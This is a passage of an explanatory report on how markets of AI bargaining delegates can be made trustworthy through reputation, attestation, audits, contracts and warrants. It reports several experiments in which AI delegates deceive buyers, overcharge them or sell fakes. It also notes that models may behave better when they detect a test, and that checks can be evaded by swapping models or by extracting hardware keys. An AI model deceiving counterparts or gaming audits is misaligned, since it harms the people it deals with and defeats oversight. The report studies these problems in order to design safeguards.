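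A limit on each sale doesn't cap what sellers spend on building a reputation, and they can't recover that money if they lose the business. Suppose two firms give away free repairs to impress a customer whose contract is worth $1,000 to either, and the bigger spender wins. If each firm is equally likely to spend any amount up to $1,000, a firm that spends $400 wins 40% of the time and breaks even on average. The same is true of every other amount in that range, so neither firm has a reason to change, and together they spend an average of $1,000, the whole value of the contract. *Runaway Competition* examines a related race among individuals who help others to attract help, which is in limited supply. The race is worse for principals if a provider sets the level of generosity, because the provider gains the reputation while its customers pay for the repairs.

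## The view that agents should prove what they have been told to do

A new seller has no ratings or history of generous deals, and a seller with a good history can change its delegate's instructions before the next sale. Advocates of verification therefore want buyers to inspect the instructions directly. If a buyer's agent could see that the seller's delegate must disclose every known fault, it could deal safely with a new seller. It could also detect a change of instructions before the deal, without waiting for other buyers to complain.

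If delegates in the donation game could see one another's types, cooperators would deal only with one another and earn 2 each, while defectors would be left with other defectors and earn 0. This would work without memory or repeated encounters. But real types are hard to see and tempting to fake, and economists were studying how much of this result holds under these conditions long before AI delegates existed.

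### Honesty that shows

A blush can give away a lie, but Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that being known to blush is still a great advantage, because others will trust a poor liar with deals they would not offer a good one.

The underlying problem goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In his example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, who promises not to go to the police. Both know that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once free, so the kidnapper kills the victim he would rather release. 鵜野 (2021) recounts Schelling's solution in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of Frank's model. The victim confesses to some crime, which the kidnapper can reveal if the victim talks. Frank thought that a conscience could do the same job. Someone who would feel terrible about breaking a promise will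 keep it, and others can rely on that if they can tell. Claiming to have a conscience doesn't help, since a cheat can claim it too. Tone of voice and facial expression are better evidence because people cannot fully control them.

In Frank's model, everyone is either honest or a cheat and gives off a signal that hints at which they are. In 鵜野's worked version, the signal is a number that averages 3 for honest people and 2 for cheats, and any value between 1 and 4 could come from either. After seeing a partner's signal, people choose between a joint venture that requires trust and a limited one that does not. With the bicycle's payoffs, an honest person earns 2 from the trusting venture if the partner is honest and −1 if the partner cheats, and 0 from the limited venture. So trust is worthwhile if the partner's chance of being honest is above one third, the same *c*/*b* threshold as before.

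That chance depends on the share of honest people in the population as well as on the signal. A signal of 2.5 is equally common among honest people and cheats. Where 30% of people are honest, someone who gives that signal has a 30% chance of being honest, and an honest partner should choose the limited venture. Where 70% are honest, the same signal means a 70% chance, which is high enough to justify more than the limited venture.

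Neither type disappears, because each spreads when it is scarce. When honest people are very rare, only a signal above 4 is convincing, because no cheat gives one. About 14% of honest people do, and they find each other and earn 2, so honest people average 0.28 while cheats get 0. When cheats are very rare, any signal above 1 is convincing. About 86% of cheats give one, so cheats average 2.57 while honest people earn 2. If the signal had no noise, honest people would take over completely. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, concludes that the more it costs to find out someone's character, the more cheats a society will have.

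Collins (2012), reviewing Frank's later book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are so hard to fake, since many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Perhaps cheats are held back mainly because people find them out and tell others, in which case reputation matters more than the signal. The doubt is stronger for AI delegates. A language model has no face, and it can write in whatever tone it is instructed to use. It can write a warm, candid-sounding message with no extra effort while hiding the latch. Any sign the seller can't fake has to come from outside the conversation.

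### A rare proof or a constant hint

In 2007, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how often counterparts would have to see each other's type, using a model where players can sometimes observe each other's preferences. If players always can, any stable outcome has to be efficient, which in the bicycle game rules out a market where everyone hides faults. Such a market is stable if players can never observe each other's preferences, but, surprisingly, it can become unstable even if they observe them very rarely.

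Suppose everyone hides faults, and a few delegates arrive that disclose them only to counterparts they recognise as like themselves. They recognise one another a tenth of the time. When two of them meet, each loses 1 by disclosing a tenth of the time and gains 3 from the other's disclosure a tenth of the time, so each averages 0.2. With everyone else they hide faults and earn 0, like the rest of the market. They therefore do slightly better than the rest and spread.

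The result depends on the signal being exact whenever players receive it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, the old equilibria are stable again, however often players receive it. A delegate that acted on such a signal would disclose faults to cheats nearly as often as to delegates of its own type, and while most counterparts are cheats, it would lose more than it gained. For AI delegates, this suggests that a proof checked by one buyer in ten could do more good than an "honest seller" badge that every buyer sees and almost any seller can get.

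### Programs that read each other

Software can show its type in a way that people cannot, because a program is also a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a theory on this. Two people each submit a program to play the game for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both submit the following rule:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

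The two texts match, so both delegates disclose their faults and earn 2. If one owner swaps in a program that always hides faults, the texts no longer match, so the other program hides its faults too and the owner who switched earns 0. Any other change to the program has the same effect, so neither owner can gain by changing it. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The delegates cooperate although they meet only once and have no record of each other.

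Reading the other program also protects a cooperative delegate from selfish counterparts like those that exploited visible cooperators in Ao and Wu's model. Tennenholtz's program is just as visible, but it cooperates only with a copy of itself.

However, the result does not guarantee fairness. Tennenholtz proved that the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold them to, which is 0 in the bicycle game. So the two owners could submit a program under which the first delegate always discloses and the second does so only 40% of the time. The first owner would earn 0.2 and the second 2.6, and the first still could not gain by switching programs. Delegates that can read each other's programs therefore still have to agree on one of these outcomes.

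The rule about identical texts is also brittle, since an extra space in one program makes both defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies what it does. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations must eventually reach a program that cooperates immediately. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector earns 0.15 on average. But the chain is 20 steps long on average, so a language-model delegate would have to simulate about 20 negotiations to hold one real one.

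*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes agents that use formal logic instead of simulating each other. Each agent looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, so the two programs' texts need not match, and a defector cannot exploit them. This works for short programs with precise rules. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called its weights, and nobody can yet prove from them that the model will cooperate. The readable part of such a delegate is its instructions.

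### What customers did when they could see the instructions

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested whether readable instructions help in markets for expert services, such as car repairs, where the customer can't judge what work was necessary. Each market had four experts and four consumers and lasted one round. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which. Solving it was worth 10 points. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. The experts posted a price for each treatment, and each consumer either picked an expert or stayed out and kept 1.6 points.

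Erlei compared three sets of rules. Without institutions, an expert could give a consumer with a big problem the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, the consumer could see which treatment the expert had used, so the expert could charge only for that one. Under liability, the expert had to solve the problem.

In the first experiment, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024, played all eight roles. Erlei varied the experts' objective and ran 40 markets for each combination of objective and rules. Every consumer approached an expert under liability, and none did without it. Even with no institutions, experts told to care about fairness or to maximise the two sides' total payoff were mostly honest, but the consumers could not see those objectives and assumed the experts would be dishonest.

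The most relevant experiment used human experts and consumers. Experts could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate both tasks to Claude. In one version, the delegate's objective was always to maximise the expert's payoff. In the other, experts picked one of four prompts: self-interest, fairness, total payoff, or no objective. A large majority delegated, and more did so when they could choose the prompt. Self-interest and total payoff were the most popular objectives, and 20% chose fairness. 610 people then played the consumers. All saw the prices and which experts had delegated, but only some saw the delegates' objectives. The table gives the share of consumers who approached an expert.

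| Rules | Expert chose the objective: hidden | Expert chose the objective: shown | All delegates self-interested: hidden | All delegates self-interested: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institutions | 66% | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Verifiability | 68% | 83% | 71% | 58% |
| Liability | 76% | 87% | 79% | 76% |

Showing consumers the delegates' objectives brought more of them into the market when experts could choose those objectives. It drove consumers away when every delegate was self-interested, though this effect was not significant under liability. Leaving was good for those consumers, because in the market without institutions a self-interested delegate charged 5 points for a treatment that worked half the time. Its customers ended up with 0 on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out.

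When experts had a choice and there were no institutions, disclosure cut the share of consumers choosing a self-interested delegate from 53% to 11% and raised the share choosing one that maximised total payoff from 20% to 58%. The latter group was willing to pay more for that objective, since their delegate charged 4 and 8 points for the two treatments, while the self-interested delegate charged 3 and 5.

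Erlei measured efficiency as the income a market generated divided by the most it could have generated. With no institutions, efficiency was 0.74 when experts chose the objective and consumers saw it, and 0.51 or 0.52 in the other three versions. Erlei puts the gain from disclosure at roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 35 for liability. Disclosure therefore achieved over half the gain of liability, and nobody had to establish afterwards whether an expert had solved the problem.

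Experts have reasons both to support and to oppose a rule that agents must prove what they have been told to do. With no institutions, experts earned the most, 1.9 points each, when all delegates were self-interested and consumers could not see this. When experts chose their delegates' objectives and consumers could see them, experts earned 1.5, while consumers' earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.9. A trade association of experts might well lobby against a disclosure rule. But once such a rule exists, an individual expert does better with a considerate delegate because it attracts more customers.

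Each market in the experiment lasted one round, so nobody could build or lose a reputation. The experiment also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Erlei did not tell the experts that consumers might see the objective they chose, so they had no reason to pick a kind one for show. Experts who knew might choose differently. Human consumers responded to disclosure, but Erlei did not test whether it would have persuaded the AI consumers, which avoided every expert who was not liable.

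The experimenters guaranteed that every disclosure was true, which is the biggest difference between the experiment and a real market. If sellers could write their own disclosures, all of them would claim a kind objective and buyers would learn nothing from the claims. Erlei expects that consumers won't trust most voluntary disclosures unless regulation backs them. Advocates of verification hope that technology can provide some of that backing.

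### How a machine can prove what it is running

The main technique, remote attestation, relies on a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts. In principle, even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside.

The chip first measures the delegate by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the program. The hash can cover the delegate's code, its instructions and the model's weights.

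Next, the buyer's agent sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip puts this number, the fingerprint and an encryption key created inside the protected area into a report. It then signs the report with a secret key built into or derived from the hardware. The random number stops the seller from reusing an old report from a time when the delegate may have had better instructions.

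The buyer's agent then checks that the report's signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the manufacturer still trusts that version of the chip's software, and that the fingerprint matches the expected one. If so, the two sides encrypt the rest of their conversation using the key from the report. Only the measured program has the matching private key, so the seller can't pass the check with one delegate and then negotiate with another.

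No one can tell from a fingerprint alone whether the delegate is honest. Somebody has to publish the code and instructions that produce it, and the buyer's agent, or someone it trusts, has to read them. Apple has used a version of this since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its AI requests. An iPhone sends those requests only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. The system protects users' privacy from Apple and does not verify how a model treats a counterpart, but it shows that ordinary phones can do this kind of checking without users noticing.

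Unlike Apple's servers, a bargaining delegate has instructions that contain secrets. If the seller publishes them in full, the buyer learns that $45 is the lowest acceptable price and offers $45. The seller could reveal only the sentence about disclosing faults, but a hidden sentence might cancel it. A better solution is a public template with a blank for the minimum price, and code that accepts only a number there. The buyer can then read every rule without learning the limit. Some principals will dislike this because it makes it harder to give a delegate unusual instructions.

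Attestation also depends on the security of the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security firm published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 worth of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted the signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines. They could then forge reports and make work on Nvidia's AI chips look protected when it was not. The attack requires physical access and administrator control, and chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical tampering. This is a serious gap for delegates, because the person with physical access could be the seller whose honesty the buyer wants to check. A seller who rents servers from a large cloud company cannot easily attach anything to them, but the buyer then has to trust the cloud company.

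### Audits, proofs and outside tests

A model's instructions are a poor guide to how it will follow them, so a buyer might prefer to know how the delegate behaved in tests. An attested audit combines such tests with proof of what was run. The auditor's tests and the developer's model go into a protected environment together, and the chip signs a report containing the score and fingerprints of the model and the tests. The developer and auditor can do this without showing each other the weights or the test questions. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on one of Meta's Llama models.

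For the bicycle sale, an auditor could run the seller's template and model through a thousand simulated sales with known faults and record how often the delegate mentioned them. Before a real sale, the buyer's agent would check that the delegate's fingerprints match the audited ones. The buyer would then have evidence of how the delegate behaves as well as how it is configured. But the audit covers only the situations in the tests, and a model that can tell a test from a real sale may behave better in the test. The audit also stops applying whenever the provider updates the model, because the new fingerprint will not match.

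Zero-knowledge proofs of inference remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. Each time the model answers, the developer generates a proof that these exact weights turned this input into this output. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow because the prover must encode billions of arithmetic steps. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving a twenty-message negotiation would take up to five hours. Proving one disputed message therefore makes more sense than proving every message in a $75 sale.

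The proof rules out a secret change of model, but it does not stop the seller from generating fifty replies and sending the one that best hides the latch, with a valid proof attached. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree in advance on the random numbers the model uses to choose its words.

Outsiders can also check which model a commercial service is running without the provider's help. They send the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model it claims to run, then test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the weights Meta had released. The difference need not mean fraud, since providers often compress models to make them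 cheaper to run.

Such tests suit a watchdog better than a buyer. They need a reference copy of the model, which is unavailable when the weights are secret, and far more questions than a buyer would ask in a bicycle sale. A delegate's private instructions would also change its answers, so a tester who did not know them could not tell whether an unexpected answer came from a different model or a different prompt. A provider that recognised the test questions could also send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else.

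### From a known prompt to known conduct

Even if the hardware is sound and the buyer's agent has correctly read the delegate's instructions, the delegate may still treat the buyer badly. In Erlei's simulations, delegates told to maximise the total payoff of both sides were honest without institutions, but under liability they overcharged consumers 92% of the time. The instruction allowed this because overcharging moves points from one side to the other without changing the total. When treatments were verifiable, delegates told to care about fairness still gave the cheap treatment to about half of the consumers with big problems. A human consumer who chose a delegate based on how its objective sounded could not have predicted either result.

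Training can also make a model behave in ways its prompt does not mention. Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a model more deceptive by rewarding it for profit, without telling it to deceive. A buyer therefore learns little from reading an unobjectionable prompt unless the model's fingerprint also matches that of a model somebody has tested.

A delegate's behavior can also change after the chip has taken its measurement, because the delegate reads messages, stores memories and looks things up. A buyer's agent could persuade it to drop a rule, or a note from an earlier sale could lead it to treat this buyer differently. If the delegate sends its requests to a model on a provider's servers, the measurement covers only the program that sends them, and the provider can change the model overnight. Running the model inside the protected environment solves that problem, but most principals use models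 they cannot download.

The simplest way to get around these checks is to keep the delegate ignorant. A seller whose delegate must disclose every known fault can leave the latch out of the notes it provides. The delegate then tells the buyer, in good faith, that it knows of no faults. Its fingerprint matches and its audit score is excellent. Attestation proves what the delegate was told to do, but not whether its principal told it the truth. The buyer would need another source for the facts, such as a bicycle shop's signed inspection report.

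These objections apply most strongly to attempts to prove that a delegate is fair. It is easier to prove that it cannot do one particular thing. The seller's code could block any offer that lacks a signed inspection report, and a buyer who has verified the code does not need to trust the model on that point. Payment systems do something similar when a customer signs a mandate that limits what an agent may spend. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and a delegate required to attach the report could still falsely claim that three other buyers are waiting.

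## The view that reputation needs contracts, stakes or liability behind it

A buyer who discovers the faulty latch after the sale can leave a bad rating, which may warn the next buyer but doesn't fix this buyer's bicycle or return the extra $10. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) makes the same criticism of online marketplaces, where ratings rely on people who have already been cheated to deter cheats. People who put enforcement first want cheating to cost the seller money on this sale, through a contract, a stake (a deposit that a cheat forfeits) or legal liability.

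### Changing the present deal

Suppose that before trading, two delegates sign a contract requiring either one to pay the other $20 if it hides a fault. That is a payment of 2 in the units of the donation game. Against a counterpart that discloses its faults, a delegate now earns 3 − 2 = 1 by hiding its own and 2 by disclosing them. Against a counterpart that hides its faults, it earns 0 by hiding, because the two payments cancel out, and −1 + 2 = 1 by disclosing. Disclosing earns more in both cases, as it would with any payment above the $10 that honesty costs.

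Unlike a track record, a contract works between strangers who will never trade again. It is as effective on a delegate's last sale as on its first, and a newcomer can sign one.

Punishing cheats through reputation also wastes trades, since a buyer who turns away a known cheat may miss out on a good bicycle. *Reputation and Litigation* (Baker and Choi, 2018) compares this kind of punishment with a warranty that lets customers sue. Lawsuits are costly too, but raising the damages punishes the firm more without requiring more lawsuits, whereas a boycott becomes harsher only if more customers refuse to buy.

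Evidence that reputation works among humans comes mostly from places with courts. The eBay buyers who paid a premium to an established seller could also rely on laws against fraud. In *Law and Reputation*, Shapira criticises scholars for assuming that market forces would work just as well without the threat of litigation, but adds that reputational punishment might become harsher without that threat. Evidence from human markets could therefore overstate or understate how well reputation would work without courts.

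*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that enforcement matters even more for machines, because nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine a software agent. On this view, only a self-executing contract can make an agent keep its commitments. But a court can fine the agent's principal, which the paper overlooks. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when an agent has authority to make a deal and says whom it represents, the contract is between the principal and the third party. If principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely trade with their agents.

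### Records, contracts and mediators compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested several of these arrangements on the same six AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

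- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players could pay into a pool that grew by half and was then split equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided whether to share the proceeds.

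The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates fully. The table's last column shows the result of a selection test in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, basic record | Agents get random partners each round and see each partner's recent rounds | 0.32 | not run |
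| Reputation, extended record | Agents also see the records of the partner's past partners, and of those partners' partners | 0.23 | not run |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partner and remember recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published rule play for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

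The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A typical mediator cooperated if both players had delegated to it and defected if only one had, much like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the one cooperative model, which is consistent with the worry that competition between principals will eliminate prosocial delegates. When a mechanism made cooperation profitable, selection instead removed the models that were bad at cooperating. The agents did not need to be kind for this to work, and they mostly justified their choices by their own gain.

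But a high average can hide an unequal split. Under contracts, the non-reasoning Gemini model scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice, a problem that usually disappeared once the models that still defected became rarer. A delegate that negotiates badly may therefore need protection from unfavorable contracts.

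### Why the extended record did worse

In theory, the extended record should have worked better, because it shows whether a partner defected against a cooperator or against another defector. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it can support full cooperation through Sugden's standing rule, provided agents are likely enough to play again. They suspect that the models could not use such long histories well, and note that people also tend to judge others by simple rules. Some further runs of the prisoner's dilemma fit this explanation. When agents saw two past rounds instead of three, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.49 with the basic record and from 0.36 to 0.54 with the extended one.

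The evidence that neither design worked well is stronger than the evidence that extra information does harm. Most of the gap between the two designs comes from the trust game, where the basic record scored 0.67 and the extended one 0.43. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extended record did better in two of the five combinations of record length and chance of another round. The scores also rose when another round became less likely, although that should make a good reputation less valuable.

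A more basic problem is that a good record did little for the models. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Against a partner that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis mostly acted selfishly at the start, so many records were bad from the beginning.

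Both designs also left out partner choice, the part of reputation that its supporters rely on most. Agents met random partners and could not choose or refuse them, so a cheat with a terrible record met as many partners as before, and the worst those partners could do was defect as well. Each agent also had to judge the records for itself, without the shared verdicts that the leading eight rules rely on. Tewolde and colleagues leave a version with built-in norms for later work.

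CoopEval did not run the selection test for reputation because each agent's result depended on a changing mix of partners, and the test compares fixed match-ups. Selection raised the score for repetition from 0.59 to 0.99, so a result for reputation could have changed the ranking, and it could also have shown cooperation collapsing. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read a long record better. CoopEval therefore shows that only giving agents records does much less than binding the agents, but it does not show how well records work when agents can walk away.

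### Ratings with and without a warrant

A warrant is a stake that a seller puts behind one claim and loses if the claim is false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings alone with ratings plus warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each market five times.

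Sellers could make high-quality goods for $4 or low-quality ones for $2, and could advertise either kind as the other. The platform fixed the prices at $8 and $3, and buyers valued the goods at $12 and $4. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4. Passing off a low-quality item as a high-quality one earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

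In the second market, sellers could also back a high-quality claim with an $8 warrant. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8, leaving the seller with a $2 loss and the buyer with a $3 gain. Cheating under a warrant therefore earns less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
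|---|---|---|
| Low-quality items sold as high-quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| All items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and buyers and sellers both earned more. With ratings alone, sellers reasoned about deception much more in rounds 8 to 10, when they had little future business left to protect. This increase did not occur with warrants, because a seller could lose the $8 in any round.

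This was not a fair test of ratings, though, because buyers had so much money that every item sold in every condition, and bad ratings lost sellers no sales. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and work out that more careful buyers with only ratings to go on would refuse anything advertised as high-quality, so only cheap goods would sell. With warrants, honest sellers would back their claims and buyers would reject unbacked ones.

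Warrants were also voluntary, so a dishonest seller could have sold fakes without one and kept the full $6. Since fakes became rarer anyway, the sellers were probably not calculating their best option. The rules for that market described the penalty in detail, which may have been enough to make GPT-4o more cautious.

Lei and colleagues then let the sellers message one another and opened the conversation with news of financial trouble. After news of higher platform fees, sellers sold 7.4 fakes per run with ratings alone and none with warrants. After news of an urgent loan payment, they sold 9.6 and 1.0 respectively. Warrants made little difference after news of a price war, when sellers sold 9.8 fakes with ratings alone and 8.0 with warrants. The researchers attribute this to squeezed profit margins, but prices in the simulation were fixed and the price war existed only as a message.

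In all three runs with ratings alone, sellers sold fewer fakes than the 14.0 they sold with warrants in the main comparison, which is even harder to explain. Changing what the sellers read apparently mattered more than adding a penalty. The results come from one model and five runs per condition, so they are better evidence for the direction of the warrant's effect than for its size.

Experiments with people also support this view. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) found that staked claims limited deception in a marketplace with 250 human participants and language models as sellers. A companion paper, *Truth Warrants*, estimates that warrants increased sales nearly twice as much as reputation signals did. Warrants also brought forward a product's first sale by almost half the length of the experiment. This would help honest new sellers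 most, since they can post a deposit but cannot yet have a good record.

### What enforcement depends on

In CoopEval, the software recorded every move without error and transferred the payments itself. Erlei's liability rule, which improved expert markets more than disclosure did, was similarly easy to apply because the software had a record of whether the expert had solved the problem. A contract about the latch is much harder to apply, because the buyer would have to prove that the seller's agent knew of the fault, and the seller holds the agent's logs. The two sides could instead agree that the seller pays if the latch fails within a month, whether or not the agent knew of the fault. That is easier to check, but an honest seller would then pay for faults nobody could have found and for damage the buyer caused.

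Warrants need a judge, and judges make mistakes. Suppose the bicycle seller's $30 promise about hidden faults is a warrant, and a judge rules on each complaint. A cheat who saves $10 by hiding the latch pays out in 60% of sales, and an honest seller pays out in 30% because some buyers complain falsely. The cheat loses $8 a sale on average and the honest seller loses $9, so honesty is still the worse choice. To deter cheating, the cheat's payout rate has to be at least 33⅓ percentage points higher than the honest seller's. Raising the $30 would reduce the gap needed, but each wrong decision would then cost an honest seller more. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains that a stake increases what an agent can lose after misconduct, but someone still has to decide what counts as misconduct.

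Deciding a dispute takes time and money, and an hour of an arbitrator's time could easily cost more than the $75 bicycle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents' agreements name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence and allow a period for cancelling large commitments, but it acknowledges that this works only at human speed.

Designers of agent markets therefore tend to keep strong enforcement for large deals. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes this arrangement in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Customer ratings are meant to cover low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes ones, a validator with money at stake can repeat the work, or the agent can supply a cryptographic proof. Repeating the work is possible for a calculation, but not for a transaction such as the sale of a bicycle. *Quantifying Trust* (2026)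 borrows from insurance and finance, and proposes holding payments in escrow, requiring collateral, having underwriters approve the risk and settling claims through a set procedure. An insurer could then compensate the buyer, but it would need a way to tell real claims from false ones.

Liability can work without a deposit, but only if there is someone to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI without legal personhood cannot be a defendant, and that its owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. Some agents may have no identifiable owner. When one agent hires another, it may also be unclear who caused the loss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that audits of delegation chains must distinguish an agent's failure to carry out a task from a malicious instruction.

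*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties every agent, including short-lived sub-agents, to a legal person, so that a principal could not avoid blame by using an agent that no longer exists. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link to a human "thin" identity and argues that it would solve only a small share of the problems. It also argues for "thick" identity, which would pick out individual agents with stable goals so that the law could give the agents themselves a reason to behave. A bicycle buyer would not need thick identity, since suing the seller would be enough.

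Enforcement and reputation both fail if an agent can vanish and return under a new name. A stake is less vulnerable because the marketplace already holds the money, but it ties up capital. If each warrant required a $30 stake, a shop with 50 bicycles on sale would have to set aside $1,500.

Enforcement can also improve the records that buyers use. In an earlier version of their model, Baker and Choi (2013) treat lawsuits as a source of information that later customers can act on. A marketplace could similarly add every upheld warrant challenge to the seller's record. Such an entry would be harder to fake than a bad rating, because the buyer would have paid a fee and someone would have checked the complaint. But many small frauds would never appear on the record, since a buyer who has lost $20 may not bother to file a challenge.

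## Whether AI agents avoid exploitative partners in experiments

All four views assume that counterparts will act on what they learn about a cheat. An exploitative delegate loses nothing from ratings, rival offers or attested instructions if buyers read them and deal with it anyway, and a warrant is useless if cheated buyers never challenge false claims.

Counterparts have to treat cheats worse than honest delegates, but they don't have to avoid every cheat. If they cooperate with honest delegates with probability *p* and with known cheats with probability *r*, then with the bicycle's payoffs an honest delegate earns 3*p* − 1 a deal and a cheat earns 3*r*. Honesty therefore earns more when *p* − *r* is above one third. That difference is zero if agents refuse everybody, and also if they trust everybody. Several teams have measured how AI agents treat exploiters, and their results conflict.

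### Agents that warn one another

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had eight language models play the donation game, with instructions to maximise their own long-term gain. No pair met twice, so agents could not reciprocate directly. In a system called ALIGN, the recipient posted a public message after each encounter about how the donor had behaved, in one of five tones. The table shows how often agents cooperated in an open-ended game, with and without these messages.

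| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Cooperation rose in every model. The researchers classify the models in the last four rows as reasoning models, and none of these ever cooperated without messages. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied a lot for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen3.

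An agent that helps everybody would score 100% on cooperation, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents avoid cheats by adding one that always defected and never posted anything. The others helped it less and less as reports of its conduct accumulated. In another test, two colluding defectors praised each other and posted false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the messages against their own experience.

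These results come from a game without a fixed end. If everyone knows which round is the last, a self-interested agent will defect in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly defected even with messages, while some chat models kept cooperating against their own interest. In an open-ended game, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents value the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so theory alone could not predict that the models would learn to use the messages.

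When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew which number was good, and even then several models did worse than with full messages. Agents may therefore avoid exploitative partners less in a marketplace that shows only a score than in one that also shows written complaints.

### Agents that can drop a partner

ALIGN's agents could withhold help from a cheat but could not choose whom they met. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), let agents choose their partners. Its RepuNet system prompts an agent after each encounter to describe its partner's reputation in words and score it from −1 to 1. The agent then decides whether to tell others and whether to keep the partner for later. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents used RepuNet in three settings: a prisoner's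 dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent entrusts money to another.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The figures are cooperation rates over the last five rounds. In the runs that Ren and colleagues illustrate, agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off the defectors.

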